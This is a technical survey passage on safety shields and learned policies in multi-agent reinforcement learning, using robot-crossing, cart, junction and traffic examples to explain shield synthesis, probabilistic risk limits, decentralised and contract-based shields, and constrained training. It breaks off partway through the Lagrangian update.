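# Fixed rule-based safety shields compared with learned policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

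## Shields, learned policies and the ways they are combined

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Its uses include traffic management, teams of robots and autonomous driving, where some errors break machines or hurt people. Designers can limit the damage with a shield, a fixed set of rules that stops actions it classes as unsafe from taking effect. They can also train the learners to behave safely, or do both. Researchers disagree about which choice is safer and how much each reduces task performance, partly because they compare different things under the same names.

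### Two robots at a crossing

In an example warehouse, two corridors cross at a single cell. Robot A starts one cell west of the crossing, heading east, and robot B starts one cell south of it, heading north. In every time step, each robot either moves forward one cell or waits. If both occupy the crossing cell at once, they collide and the episode (one run of the task) ends. Otherwise the episode ends when both are across, or after 20 steps.

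Each robot is an *agent*. The *state* is the full situation, here the positions of both robots. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent's sensors detect. It may not include the other robot if shelves block the view. The two actions chosen in the same step form a *joint action*, written (go, wait) when A goes and B waits. After each joint action, every agent receives a number called a *reward*. For example, a robot might lose 1 point for every step until it is across, gain 10 for getting across and lose 30 in a collision. Its *return* is the total reward over the episode. With these rewards, if A goes first and B follows one step behind, A has a return of 8 and B a return of 7. A collision in the first step gives each a return of −31, and two robots that wait for the whole episode get −20 each. Many papers also multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ^*t*, where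 the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more.

A *policy* maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A learning algorithm typically starts from near-random choices and shifts the policy towards actions that led to high returns. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes the agents and their environment as a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a function *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ under the joint action *a*. The agents' interests may coincide, conflict, or partly coincide and partly conflict. The robots' interests at the crossing are mixed because a collision harms both, but each benefits from going first.

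Because *P* depends on the joint action, neither robot alone determines the outcome of its action. Let *q* be the probability that B goes in the first step. If A goes, it earns an average of 8(1 − *q*) − 31*q*, or 8 − 39*q*. Early in training, B moves at random, so *q* is 0.5 and A loses an average of 11.5 points by going. Once B yields nine times in ten, A gains an average of 4.1 points from the same action in the same state, although only B's policy has changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that it invalidates an assumption behind the proofs that single learners converge. It also creates a safety problem, because if A has learned to go when B used to yield, a later change in B's policy can cause a collision without any change in A's.

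### A guard outside the policy

During exploration, an agent tries actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of those consequences are bad. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, when the agent only takes the actions it rates best, nothing guarantees that it will avoid unsafe ones. They sort the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost that training must keep low (constrained training), and blocking unsafe actions at execution time. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action, blocks unsafe ones and lets safe ones through unchanged. The policy still handles everything else about the task, including speed and energy use.

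Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define "unsafe" in terms of risk. The risk of action *a* in state *s* is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The designer picks a threshold δ, and the shield allows *a* when risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ δ. At the crossing, (go, go) has a risk of 1 and the other three joint actions have a risk of 0, so a shield with δ = 0 blocks only (go, go). Higher thresholds suit settings where outcomes are partly random. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. With a zero-risk shield, the drone took a long detour around the buildings. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk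 shield or no shield.

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In *masking*, or pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In *correction*, or post-shielding, the policy chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as modified versions of several standard algorithms do. Correction works with any algorithm and with policies that have already finished training.

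With several agents, masking can block safe actions, a problem that does not arise with one agent. Three joint actions at the crossing are safe, but if the robots choose independently, no pair of separate lists allows exactly those three. If "go" is on both lists, the robots can choose (go, go), which is unsafe. The shield must therefore remove "go" from one robot's list, which decides the right of way before either robot has chosen. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, select the largest set of safe joint actions that can be split into separate lists. At the crossing, that might leave A free to go or wait while B may only wait. The safe joint action (wait, go) is lost, and permissiveness, the share of safe actions that a shield still allows, drops to two thirds.

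A central shield, which checks the joint action of the whole team, can avoid this loss by correcting actions after the agents choose them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require their shield to change as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, a blue robot and an orange robot are in neighbouring cells of a six-cell corridor. If blue stayed and orange moved left, they would collide, so the shield changes (stay, left) to (stay, stay) and penalizes the orange robot by one point.

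The charge affects what the robot learns. Suppose both robots at the crossing propose to go and the shield holds B back. B then gets across one step after A and earns 7, the same as if it had proposed to wait. If training credits that 7 to B's proposal to go, B has no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. With a charge of one point, the unsafe proposal earns 6 while proposing to wait earns 7, so B can learn to yield.

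Another option is to credit the reward to the action that the shield executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Könighofer and colleagues recommend this, but the experimental support is mixed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of reporting corrections to a learner that had to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Penalising every correction produced the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate (the share of steps on which the shield changed the action). Crediting the executed action helped when the shield moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when the shield substituted a random safe action. Some algorithms are designed to learn only from actions that their current policy produced, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment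 had a single learner, so the ranking may not hold for teams.

### Written by hand or computed from a model

A programmer can write the shield for the crossing as a one-line rule that makes B wait if both robots propose to enter. An algorithm can also synthesise a shield from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement, by working out which actions still leave a safe way to continue.

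A synthesised shield and a hand-written guard can behave differently when harm comes long after the action that made it unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero. The synthesised shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 more. A hand-written guard that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late. In the warehouse, a guard that checks only the cells next to the crossing would also act too late for a loaded robot that needs three cells to stop.

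Synthesis still leaves room for human error because someone has to write the model and the requirement. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to that model. If the warehouse model leaves out forklifts, the shield will not stop a robot from driving into one. Pranger and Könighofer, whose software automates much of the rest of the process, say that building a faithful model remains a formidable challenge.

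Shields come from runtime enforcement, the practice of attaching a monitor to a finished program to correct its outputs while it runs. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute such monitors for programs that respond continuously to their inputs (reactive systems), and named the monitors shields. In a 2018 AAAI paper, Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, adapted the method to a single reinforcement learner. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method, based on a theorem prover, at about the same time. In 2021 ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shielding to several learners with a central shield for their joint action. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on their grid maps they could not compute a central shield for more than two. They therefore also built a factored version, in which several shields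 each cover one region of the map.

### What "rules versus learning" can mean

The phrase covers several arrangements that behave quite differently at the crossing. One of them, a *rule-based policy*, involves no learning. It is a hand-written program that chooses every action, for example "A always goes; B waits while A is next to the crossing, and otherwise goes". The returns are 8 and 7 from the first day, without a collision. But if A breaks down beside the crossing, B waits until the episode ends, because the programmer did not foresee the breakdown. A shield does much less than this program. It does not choose routes or make the robots move, and two robots that wait forever satisfy it completely.

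Robots that train a *learned policy* without a shield have to collide before they learn to avoid collisions. If both robots choose their first actions at random, they crash on that step one time in four. With a 30-point penalty, crashes should become rarer and the robots will probably settle on an order, but nothing certifies that they have. A high return is weak evidence of safety here. In a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

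A learned policy can also work under a fixed shield. With the shield on during both training and deployment, the robots never collide as long as the model is right, and they only have to learn to get across quickly. Removing the shield after training is risky, though some designers might prefer to use it only to protect the hardware while the policy is still poor. If B was never penalized for its corrections, both robots may still propose to go, and each would then lose 31 points on the first unshielded step. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training. This holds even when training punishes unsafe proposals, since punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

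A shield can instead be added only at deployment, which suits robots that train in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) deliberately places its shield outside the learned components in this way. The risk is that the policy may work badly with a shield that was absent from its training. Suppose that two trained robots meet at a crossing and always propose to go, and that the shield responds by making both wait. The state doesn't change, so the robots keep making the same proposals and stand at the crossing until time runs out. A shield that held back only one of them would let the other through.

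In the last arrangement the guard itself comes from data. A *learned shield* at the crossing might estimate the probability of a collision from past approaches and block "go" whenever the estimate is too high. Designs vary in how much they leave to learning:

- A recovery policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, is a second policy trained to take over when the main one is likely to enter an unsafe state.
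- *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small region with a known safe controller and uses new data to propose a larger one. The method adopts the larger region only after a certification test on separately collected data.

The main advantage of a learned shield is that it can work where nobody has a good model. But its early estimates rest on few observations, and at the crossing they also depend on how B happened to behave while the data were collected. A fixed shield can avoid that dependence if it is designed for B's worst possible behaviour. It also stays the same while the policies change. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms with convergence guarantees for a single agent keep them under a shield, provided that the shield's corrections do not change over time. That result does not cover a shield that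 keeps learning, which in a team also adds another source of change to an environment that was already changing.

Yang and Yoshida compared many of these arrangements using two robots on a three-by-three grid, each able to see one cell around it. They trained one policy only to reach its targets and another with an added penalty for collisions. They trained two more under shields, one strict and one permissive, and also added each shield to the first policy after training. Both unshielded policies collided, though less often as training went on. The penalty made collisions fall faster but slightly reduced arrivals. Every shielded combination had zero collisions throughout. The permissive shield produced the most arrivals whether it was present during training or added afterwards, so the timing made little difference on this small task.

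Yang and Yoshida tested a strict and a permissive shield on two robots moving at random on a four-by-four grid. Without a shield, the robots collided in 72.7% of runs and reached their targets in the other 27.3%. When the robots could see two cells around them, both shields eliminated collisions. However, the robots reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs under the strict shield, which often held them in place, compared with 92.9% under the permissive one. Random movement succeeds so often with the permissive shield that this task leaves little for learning to improve. With three robots that could see only one cell around them, the permissive shield reached a point in 41.4% of runs where it could offer no action guaranteed to be safe, and arrivals fell to 25.6%.

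The strict and permissive shields had the same number of collisions in the two-robot test, but one produced eighteen times as many arrivals as the other. A comparison of which arrangement is safer must therefore also consider how much the safety measures reduce performance, and what evidence could establish either result. It must specify whether the violations happened in training or in deployment, how often the agents completed the task, how often the shield intervened or failed, and whether the rules and the learned policies had the same information.

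## What can be proved about a fixed shield, for one agent and for a team

Designers can prove that a shield prevents all violations, rather than only measuring how often violations occur. The proof covers every policy used with the shield, even one that acts at random, but it relies on assumptions about the environment. For a single agent and a requirement that allows no risk, the same proof also shows that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. This second result fails if designers accept some risk or if several agents have to choose without communicating.

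### Computing the shield

Synthesis takes two inputs, a safety requirement and a model. Engineers usually write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example G(*r* ∨ X*g*), which means that at every step (G), either *r* holds now or *g* holds at the next step (X). Every violation of the requirement must be detectable after finitely many steps. "The robots never collide" meets this condition, but "each robot eventually gets across" does not, because a robot that has waited for an hour might still cross later. An algorithm turns the requirement into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and enters a bad state as soon as a violation occurs.

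The model lists what can follow each action, and it can be coarse. For two robots in a corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues record only the distance between them and how each pair of moves changes it. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) also models only relative positions and leaves out rewards and walls, so one shield works on four different maps.

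The algorithm combines the model and the automaton into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment can pick any event the model permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent because a guarantee has to cover the worst case, even though real environments are rarely hostile.

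Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In every step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves that many cells. It crashes if it has fewer free cells ahead than it moves. The algorithm starts with all the states in which the cart has not crashed, and removes those from which every action leads out of the set:

1. The first round removes speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one. Even if the cart brakes, it hits the wall in the next step.
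2. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells. Braking would bring the cart to speed 2 with no free cells, a state that the first round removed.
3. The third round finds nothing to remove, so the algorithm stops.

The states that remain form the *winning region*. Here it contains speeds 0 and 1 at any distance, speed 2 with at least one free cell, and speed 3 with at least three. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region. If a cart at speed 2 with four free cells accelerates, it moves three cells and has one left, so a guard that looked only one step ahead would allow this. But at speed 3 with one free cell a crash is unavoidable, so the shield blocks the acceleration and allows the cart to brake or keep its speed.

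### The theorem and its assumptions

If the system starts in the winning region and executes only actions that the shield allows, it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction. The region contains no unsafe states, every state in it has at least one allowed action, and every outcome of an allowed action is also in the region. A system in the region at one step is therefore still in it at the next. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses among the allowed actions, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training.

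The shield is also as permissive as possible. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) recall in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that each pair of model and requirement has a unique most permissive shield, which allows every action that any correct shield would allow. The winning region yields this shield, so it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation.

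The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- **The model is correct.** The real environment must never do anything that the model rules out. The reverse error is harmless for safety: events that appear in the model but never happen only make the shield stricter. Even for small grid worlds, Melcer and colleagues went through several versions of their model, each with subtle but serious bugs.
- **The requirement is complete.** A shield that keeps the cart off the wall will let it brake so hard that its load falls off, unless someone thought to forbid that too.
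- **The shield can observe the state.** If a sensor reports three free cells when there are two, the shield may allow speed 3 in a state from which the cart cannot stop.
- **The start is safe.** A cart that starts at speed 3 with one free cell will crash under any shield.

### Limits on risk

Worst-case reasoning can make a shield uselessly strict. Suppose the model allows the cart's brakes to fail at any step. The opponent in the game can then make them fail every time, so the algorithm removes every state in which the cart is moving, and the shield keeps it parked. This happens even if the brakes actually fail only once in a million times. To let the cart move, designers need a model with probabilities, known as a Markov decision process (MDP), and a requirement such as "the probability of ever crashing is at most 1%".

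The shields with a risk threshold δ from the previous section check each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such checks do not bound the risk of the whole run. In one of its examples, the agent passes through three stages, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. At each of the first two, the agent can either play safe or take a gamble that fails 10% of the time. An agent that gambles once fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so a threshold of 20% allows the gamble at the first stage. It also allows the gamble at the second, because the check there ignores the risk that the agent has already run. But an agent that gambles twice fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The excess can be much larger in longer tasks, since an agent that takes a 1% risk a hundred times fails with a probability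 of 63%. In one of the paper's tests, a power-management agent whose shield used per-action thresholds failed 47.9% of the time under a limit of 1%, exactly as often as with no shield.

Thresholds can also leave the agent with no permitted action. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. Because this shield also ignores past risk, the agent can reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then allows the safest available action and any that are nearly as safe, which keeps the system running but at a higher risk than the designer chose.

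At a limit of zero, the shield from the winning region enforces the overall limit and still allows every safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both. Their proof uses a small example with a limit of 50%. A coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe exit and an exit that leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit. There are two such policies, one for each room, and a shield that allows both must also allow a policy that takes the bad exit in both rooms and so always fails.

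Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the bad exit. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad exit only in the left room. If the shield allows it, it must block the bad exit in the right room, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad exit only there. Whether the choice is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the room it never entered, which the shield cannot observe.

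A shield must therefore make some assumption about the paths not taken. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which treats those paths as if the agent had behaved as dangerously as possible. It enforces the limit, but in their tests it was overly conservative. Their optimistic shield treats the paths as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible. It allows every safe policy but can let the agent exceed the limit. *Saturated* shields fall between the two. They enforce the limit and could not allow one more policy without breaking it. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the bad exit on the left and forbids it on the right, and another does the opposite. Neither is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to choose between them.

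Heck and colleagues approximate saturated shields by going through a log of an agent's choices and adding each one to the allowed set if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one. The shield may grow only between episodes. If it could grow during an episode, it would allow the bad exit in the left room in one episode and the bad exit in the right room in another, so it would never block a policy that is reckless in both rooms.

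Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the impossibility by requiring more information from the agent. Their shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run. With each action, the agent must state the budget it wants in each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities the model permits, does not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can ask for 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, which lets it take the bad exit on the left but not on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits exactly the safe policies. This is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues because here the agent commits to a budget for both rooms before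 the coin toss.

The budget gives the agent more to learn, because it becomes part of the state and dividing it becomes part of the action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves safety and near-optimal reward when the safety-relevant probabilities are known, but notes that the larger state and action spaces may slow learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the known probabilities with ranges estimated from data, and their guarantee then holds with a stated confidence.

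### Two cars and three safe joint actions

A shield that monitors only one member of a team has a similar problem to the shield in the coin example, because the safety of an action depends on choices that the shield cannot observe. A central shield avoids this problem by treating the whole team as one player in the game, whose action is the joint action, so the theorem applies unchanged.

But the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. The number of joint positions also grows exponentially. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for a column of three cars, two of them controlled by agents, and gave up after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. The computation finished only after they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 to 50,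 and it still took 78 minutes. A central shield also needs fast communication, since no agent can act until the shield has received every agent's proposed action.

The alternative is a separate shield for each agent. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates a possible drawback with a minimal example. Two cars meet at a junction, and each can wait (0) or go (1). Only (1,1), where both go, is unsafe.

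| Arrangement | Joint actions allowed | Share of safe joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | 3 of 3 |
| Separate masks, car 1 has right of way | (0,0), (1,0) | 2 of 3 |
| Separate masks, no assumption about the other car | (0,0) | 1 of 3 |

The first two rows match the two robots at the crossing. Each agent has a separate mask, which lists the actions it may choose from. The two masks cannot both contain action 1, so together they allow at most two joint actions.

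Allowing even two of the safe combinations requires an agreement about which car waits. Car 1 may have 1 on its list only because car 2 is certain to wait. Without that knowledge, a designer can list only actions that are safe whatever the other car does. Going does not meet that condition, so both masks shrink to {0} and the cars wait forever. Listing every action that is safe in at least one case would instead put 1 on both lists and permit the collision. Brorholt and colleagues use the same four combinations to show that this naive way of splitting a requirement is unsound.

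The number of safe joint actions lost grows with the team. If ten cars meet and at most one may go, there are eleven safe joint actions: all wait, or exactly one of the ten goes. A central shield keeps all eleven, separate masks keep two, and masks without assumptions keep one. All three are equally safe, but the shields without coordination are less permissive. Remedies either let the agents coordinate while they run or settle as much as possible in advance.

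### Dividing the map or dividing the shield

The factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues keep some coordination at run time. Each shield covers whichever agents are inside its region of the map, so its size depends on how many agents the region can hold. The difficult cases occur at the borders between regions. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of a six-cell corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6. A robot moving from cell 4 to cell 3 must request to leave one shield and join the other. If a second robot is standing in cell 3, the shield there blocks the move. The first robot then has to stay in cell 4, even though the other shield would have allowed it to leave, so that shield must not have let another robot into cell 4 in the meantime. The proof works because each shield accounts for the possibility that a departure is blocked. It also relies on a default action, such as standing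 still, that is always safe.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their maps by hand and note that the handover at borders can delay agents. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method does little to reduce shield size when many agents interact in the same place, since a crowded region needs a shield almost as large as the central one. They also describe a later variant in which the shields of nearby agents merge as needed. This variant checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

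Melcer and colleagues eliminate communication at run time. Computing separate shields directly from a requirement is hard and may in some cases be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve them all, so they first compute a central shield and then split it. For every situation, their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries adding actions for one agent at a time, keeping an addition only if every new combination is safe. At the junction, it might start from (0,0). Adding 1 for car 1 creates (1,0), which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding 1 for car 2 would then create (0,1) and the unsafe (1,1), so the algorithm rejects it, and car 1 gets the right of way. If the algorithm had started from (0,1), car 2 would have gotten it.

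A shield can have a memory, so the algorithm also checks that each agent's shield can update its own after every step without communication about what the other agents did. Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with agents that each control a water valve and can see only the flow through the others' valves. A valve with no flow might be closed, or it might be open at a moment when no water is coming through. If the central shield distinguishes the two cases, the separate shields cannot track its memory. The algorithm rejects any action that would create such an ambiguity.

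Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting shields enforce everything the central shield enforced. On average, the separate shields can allow almost as many joint actions as the central one. In their grid worlds, two agents have 25 joint actions, of which the central shield allows 23.30 on average and the separate shields 22.07. But the loss is concentrated where agents compete for the same cell, as at the junction, and the average understates it there because agents are usually far apart. The method also needs a central shield to start from, so it saves communication but not computation.

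### Promises between agents

Brorholt and colleagues never compute the central shield. In their column of cars, each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and must keep that gap above 0 and below 200. No separate shield exists for most of the cars, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stops and can no longer control the gap in front.

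Human drivers deal with this by trusting the driver behind to brake, and Brorholt and colleagues base a proof rule on the same assumption. The rearmost car's shield guarantees its gap without relying on any other car. The next car's shield guarantees its own gap on the assumption that the rearmost car's guarantee holds, and so on up the column. The whole column is safe if each guarantee can be kept by assuming only those of the cars behind, and if the separate shields are compatible. The assumptions hold at run time because each car's shield enforces its guarantee, whatever the car's policy has learned. Computing the shields took 3 seconds for the reduced problem, compared with 78 minutes for the central shield, and 6.5 seconds for the full range of gaps. Because all the cars are alike, one shield served all nine agents in a column of ten.

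This *assume-guarantee* method has two main limitations. Someone has to find suitable promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. The promises also cannot be circular, so no car can rely on a promise that depends on its own. At the junction, car 2 would promise to wait and car 1 could then go or wait, which allows the same two joint actions as before.

Adalat and colleagues allow promises that depend on each other. This circularity is dangerous because two false promises can each appear true if the other is assumed to be true. Their algorithm therefore tests the complete set of promises, called a contract, at once. It runs the same elimination as for the cart, with an additional condition. A state survives only if no agent has broken a promise in it and some set of separate masks keeps every outcome among the surviving states. If the starting state survives, the agents can keep all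 their promises together from the first step, and the contract is certified.

In one of their environments, a runner must pass through doors that stay open only while two other agents stand on pressure plates, and it must always be able to get back. Without assumptions about the other agents, the runner's mask has to keep it away from the doors, because either of them might step off its plate. If both promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, and their masks enforce this, the runner can go through.

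A single contract at the junction still allows only two joint actions. But the designer can certify a library of contracts in advance, including one that requires car 2 to wait and another that requires car 1 to wait. During training, a selection algorithm tries the contracts for blocks of episodes and increasingly favours those with the highest recent team return. It switches only between episodes, so the safety proof still holds. The team can therefore use all three safe joint actions over the course of training, but only two in any one episode.

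Adalat and colleagues also prove that if at least one contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the best return available under the library equals the best safe return. This condition may not hold, because the search covers only short promises. Even when it does, nothing guarantees that the selection algorithm or the learners will find the best policy. The elimination runs over the combined state of the whole team, so the exponential growth remains unless a small model is enough. They also point out that a stricter contract can make learning easier by removing choices on which the agents would otherwise fail to coordinate, so a shield that allows fewer actions can lead to better team performance.

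### Testing a backup policy at every step

All of these methods compute the safe actions before the agents start. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead checks while the robots run that they can still stop safely. Its method, multi-agent model predictive shielding, needs a backup policy such as "brake as hard as possible". Before each step, it simulates one step of the learned policies followed by the backup policy. If every robot comes safely to rest in the simulation, the learned policies may act.

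Otherwise, the robots that would not recover switch to the backup policy, and the method repeats the test. It may have to repeat it several times, because a robot that brakes can get in another's way. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the middle of three robots brakes to avoid an obstacle, which forces the robot on its right to brake too, while the one on its left carries on. For ten robots, this method needs at most 11 tests, whereas trying every combination could take 1,024.

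The proof is again by induction. If the backup policy can bring all the robots safely to rest from the current state, the method can always find a next state with the same property, if necessary by switching every robot to the backup policy. The proof assumes that the robots start at rest, that their movements are deterministic, and that the simulator predicts them exactly. The method also needs a central controller that knows every robot's policy, and Brorholt and colleagues criticise it as not scalable for this reason. The guarantee covers only states from which the backup policy works. If a robot could avoid a collision by swerving but not by braking, a method whose backup policy only brakes will stop it earlier than necessary.

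At the junction, the method allows all three safe joint actions, as a central shield does. But if both cars propose to go, neither passes the test and both must wait. If their trained policies keep proposing to go, the cars can get stuck, as at the crossing in the previous section.

### What partial observation adds

Right of way works only if both cars recognise the situation in which it applies. If the cars have different views of the junction and each believes it has priority, both may go. Melcer and colleagues therefore require that every agent can work out the same description of the situation from its own observations. They note that such a description can be difficult or impossible to find when agents see very different things.

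The local shields of Yang and Yoshida do not need a shared description. Each tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. Suppose car 1 approaches a junction in fog. If another car with priority is coming, car 1 must wait, and if the junction is empty, it may wait or go. Only waiting is acceptable in both situations, so the shield forbids going even when the road is clear. Not knowing the situation therefore reduces permissiveness, in addition to the loss from not knowing the other car's choice.

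It can also leave a shield with no action it can allow. If a truck without brakes might be coming up behind, car 1 would have to go in one possible situation and wait in another, so no action is safe in both. Yang and Yoshida call this shield failure, and the guarantee no longer holds once it happens. Shield failure is why their permissive shield stopped so often in the three-robot test described earlier, where the robots could see one cell around them. When they could see two cells, it happened in only 2.2% of runs.

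Shields with memory can make up for some of what the agents cannot see. In one environment, Melcer and colleagues had two agents with momentum observe only their relative positions, not their speeds. The shields inferred the speeds from how the positions changed between steps, and never allowed an unsafe action. Yang and Yoshida give a more extreme example, in which two robots see nothing at all. A shield that relied only on the current observation could not help them, because the observation never changes. But if the designer knows where the robots start, the shields can store a collision-free sequence of moves and count the steps. The robots then reach their targets without colliding, though the shields choose every move.

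## What training for safety can promise

The proofs in the previous section require a model and a written safety requirement, and designers often lack one or both. Training for safety needs only a signal that reports harm when it occurs, so designers can use it where they cannot compute a shield. Its guarantees are weaker because they usually limit the average harm rather than the harm in every run, and their proofs assume exact calculations that neural networks only approximate. Some methods learn the shield itself from experience, which reduces what designers must know in advance but gives up the guarantee of safety during training.

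### The case for learning

A robot penalized for every collision can learn to avoid forklifts that its designers left out of the warehouse model, if it encounters some in training. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* that shielding requires known dynamics, whereas multi-agent reinforcement learning can work from observed runs alone.

Writing a complete list of rules can be as hard as building a model. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of traffic rules such as "keep left unless overtaking", which depend on context, vary between jurisdictions and change over time. Their method accepts a rule as ordinary text. One language model summarises the rule, another judges at each step whether an agent is breaking it, and training penalises violations.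 In a task with two simulated walking robots, the average violation score was 5.8, compared with 22.4 for robots that received the rule but were not penalised for breaking it. The average reward was only slightly lower, at 11.6 compared with 12.5. These averages cover three training runs, and the comparison does not show whether learned penalties work as well as hand-written ones. Wang and colleagues describe the safety as empirical rather than guaranteed, and suggest adding a shield.

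Training can also produce ways of cooperating that a shield would not supply. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing a large package towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. A shield could stop the package from hitting the obstacle, but this manoeuvre has to come from the policy.

Finally, a learned policy can adjust its caution to current conditions. In a traffic simulation by Zheng and colleagues, six outer regions send vehicles through a central one, which must not hold more than about 8,786. Vehicles leave the centre at a randomly varying rate. A fixed cap on arrivals would have to suit the slowest rate, but agents that observe the rate can admit more vehicles when the centre empties quickly. Agents trained with the limit completed 71.4% as many trips as agents trained without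 it, and the centre spent 0.3% as much time overloaded. A synthesised shield could also respond to the exit rate, but it would need a model of the traffic.

### Putting a price on harm

The simplest way to train for safety is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Garg and colleagues report that policies trained with collision penalties had no violations in tests with few agents, but had violation rates above 3% with eight agents in one study and twenty in another. A very large penalty makes the reward more variable, which tends to worsen learning.

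Constrained training lets the designer set a limit instead of a penalty. Alongside the reward, the environment produces a cost, such as 1 for every second that a robot spends within a metre of a worker. If *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π, *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) its expected total cost and *d* the budget, the problem is to

maximise *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ *d*.

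Suppose a warehouse robot has a fast route with a return of 10 and an average cost of 5, and a slow route with a return of 6 and an average cost of 1. If its budget allows an average cost of 2, it can take the fast route on at most a quarter of its trips, which gives an average return of 7. This is the best it can do, and it requires choosing between the routes at random.

Many algorithms find such a balance with the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the cost in one formula:

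*L*(π, λ) = *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) − λ(*J*<sub>C</sub>(π) − *d*).

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret the multiplier λ as the price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*<sub>C</sub>(π) − *d*)).

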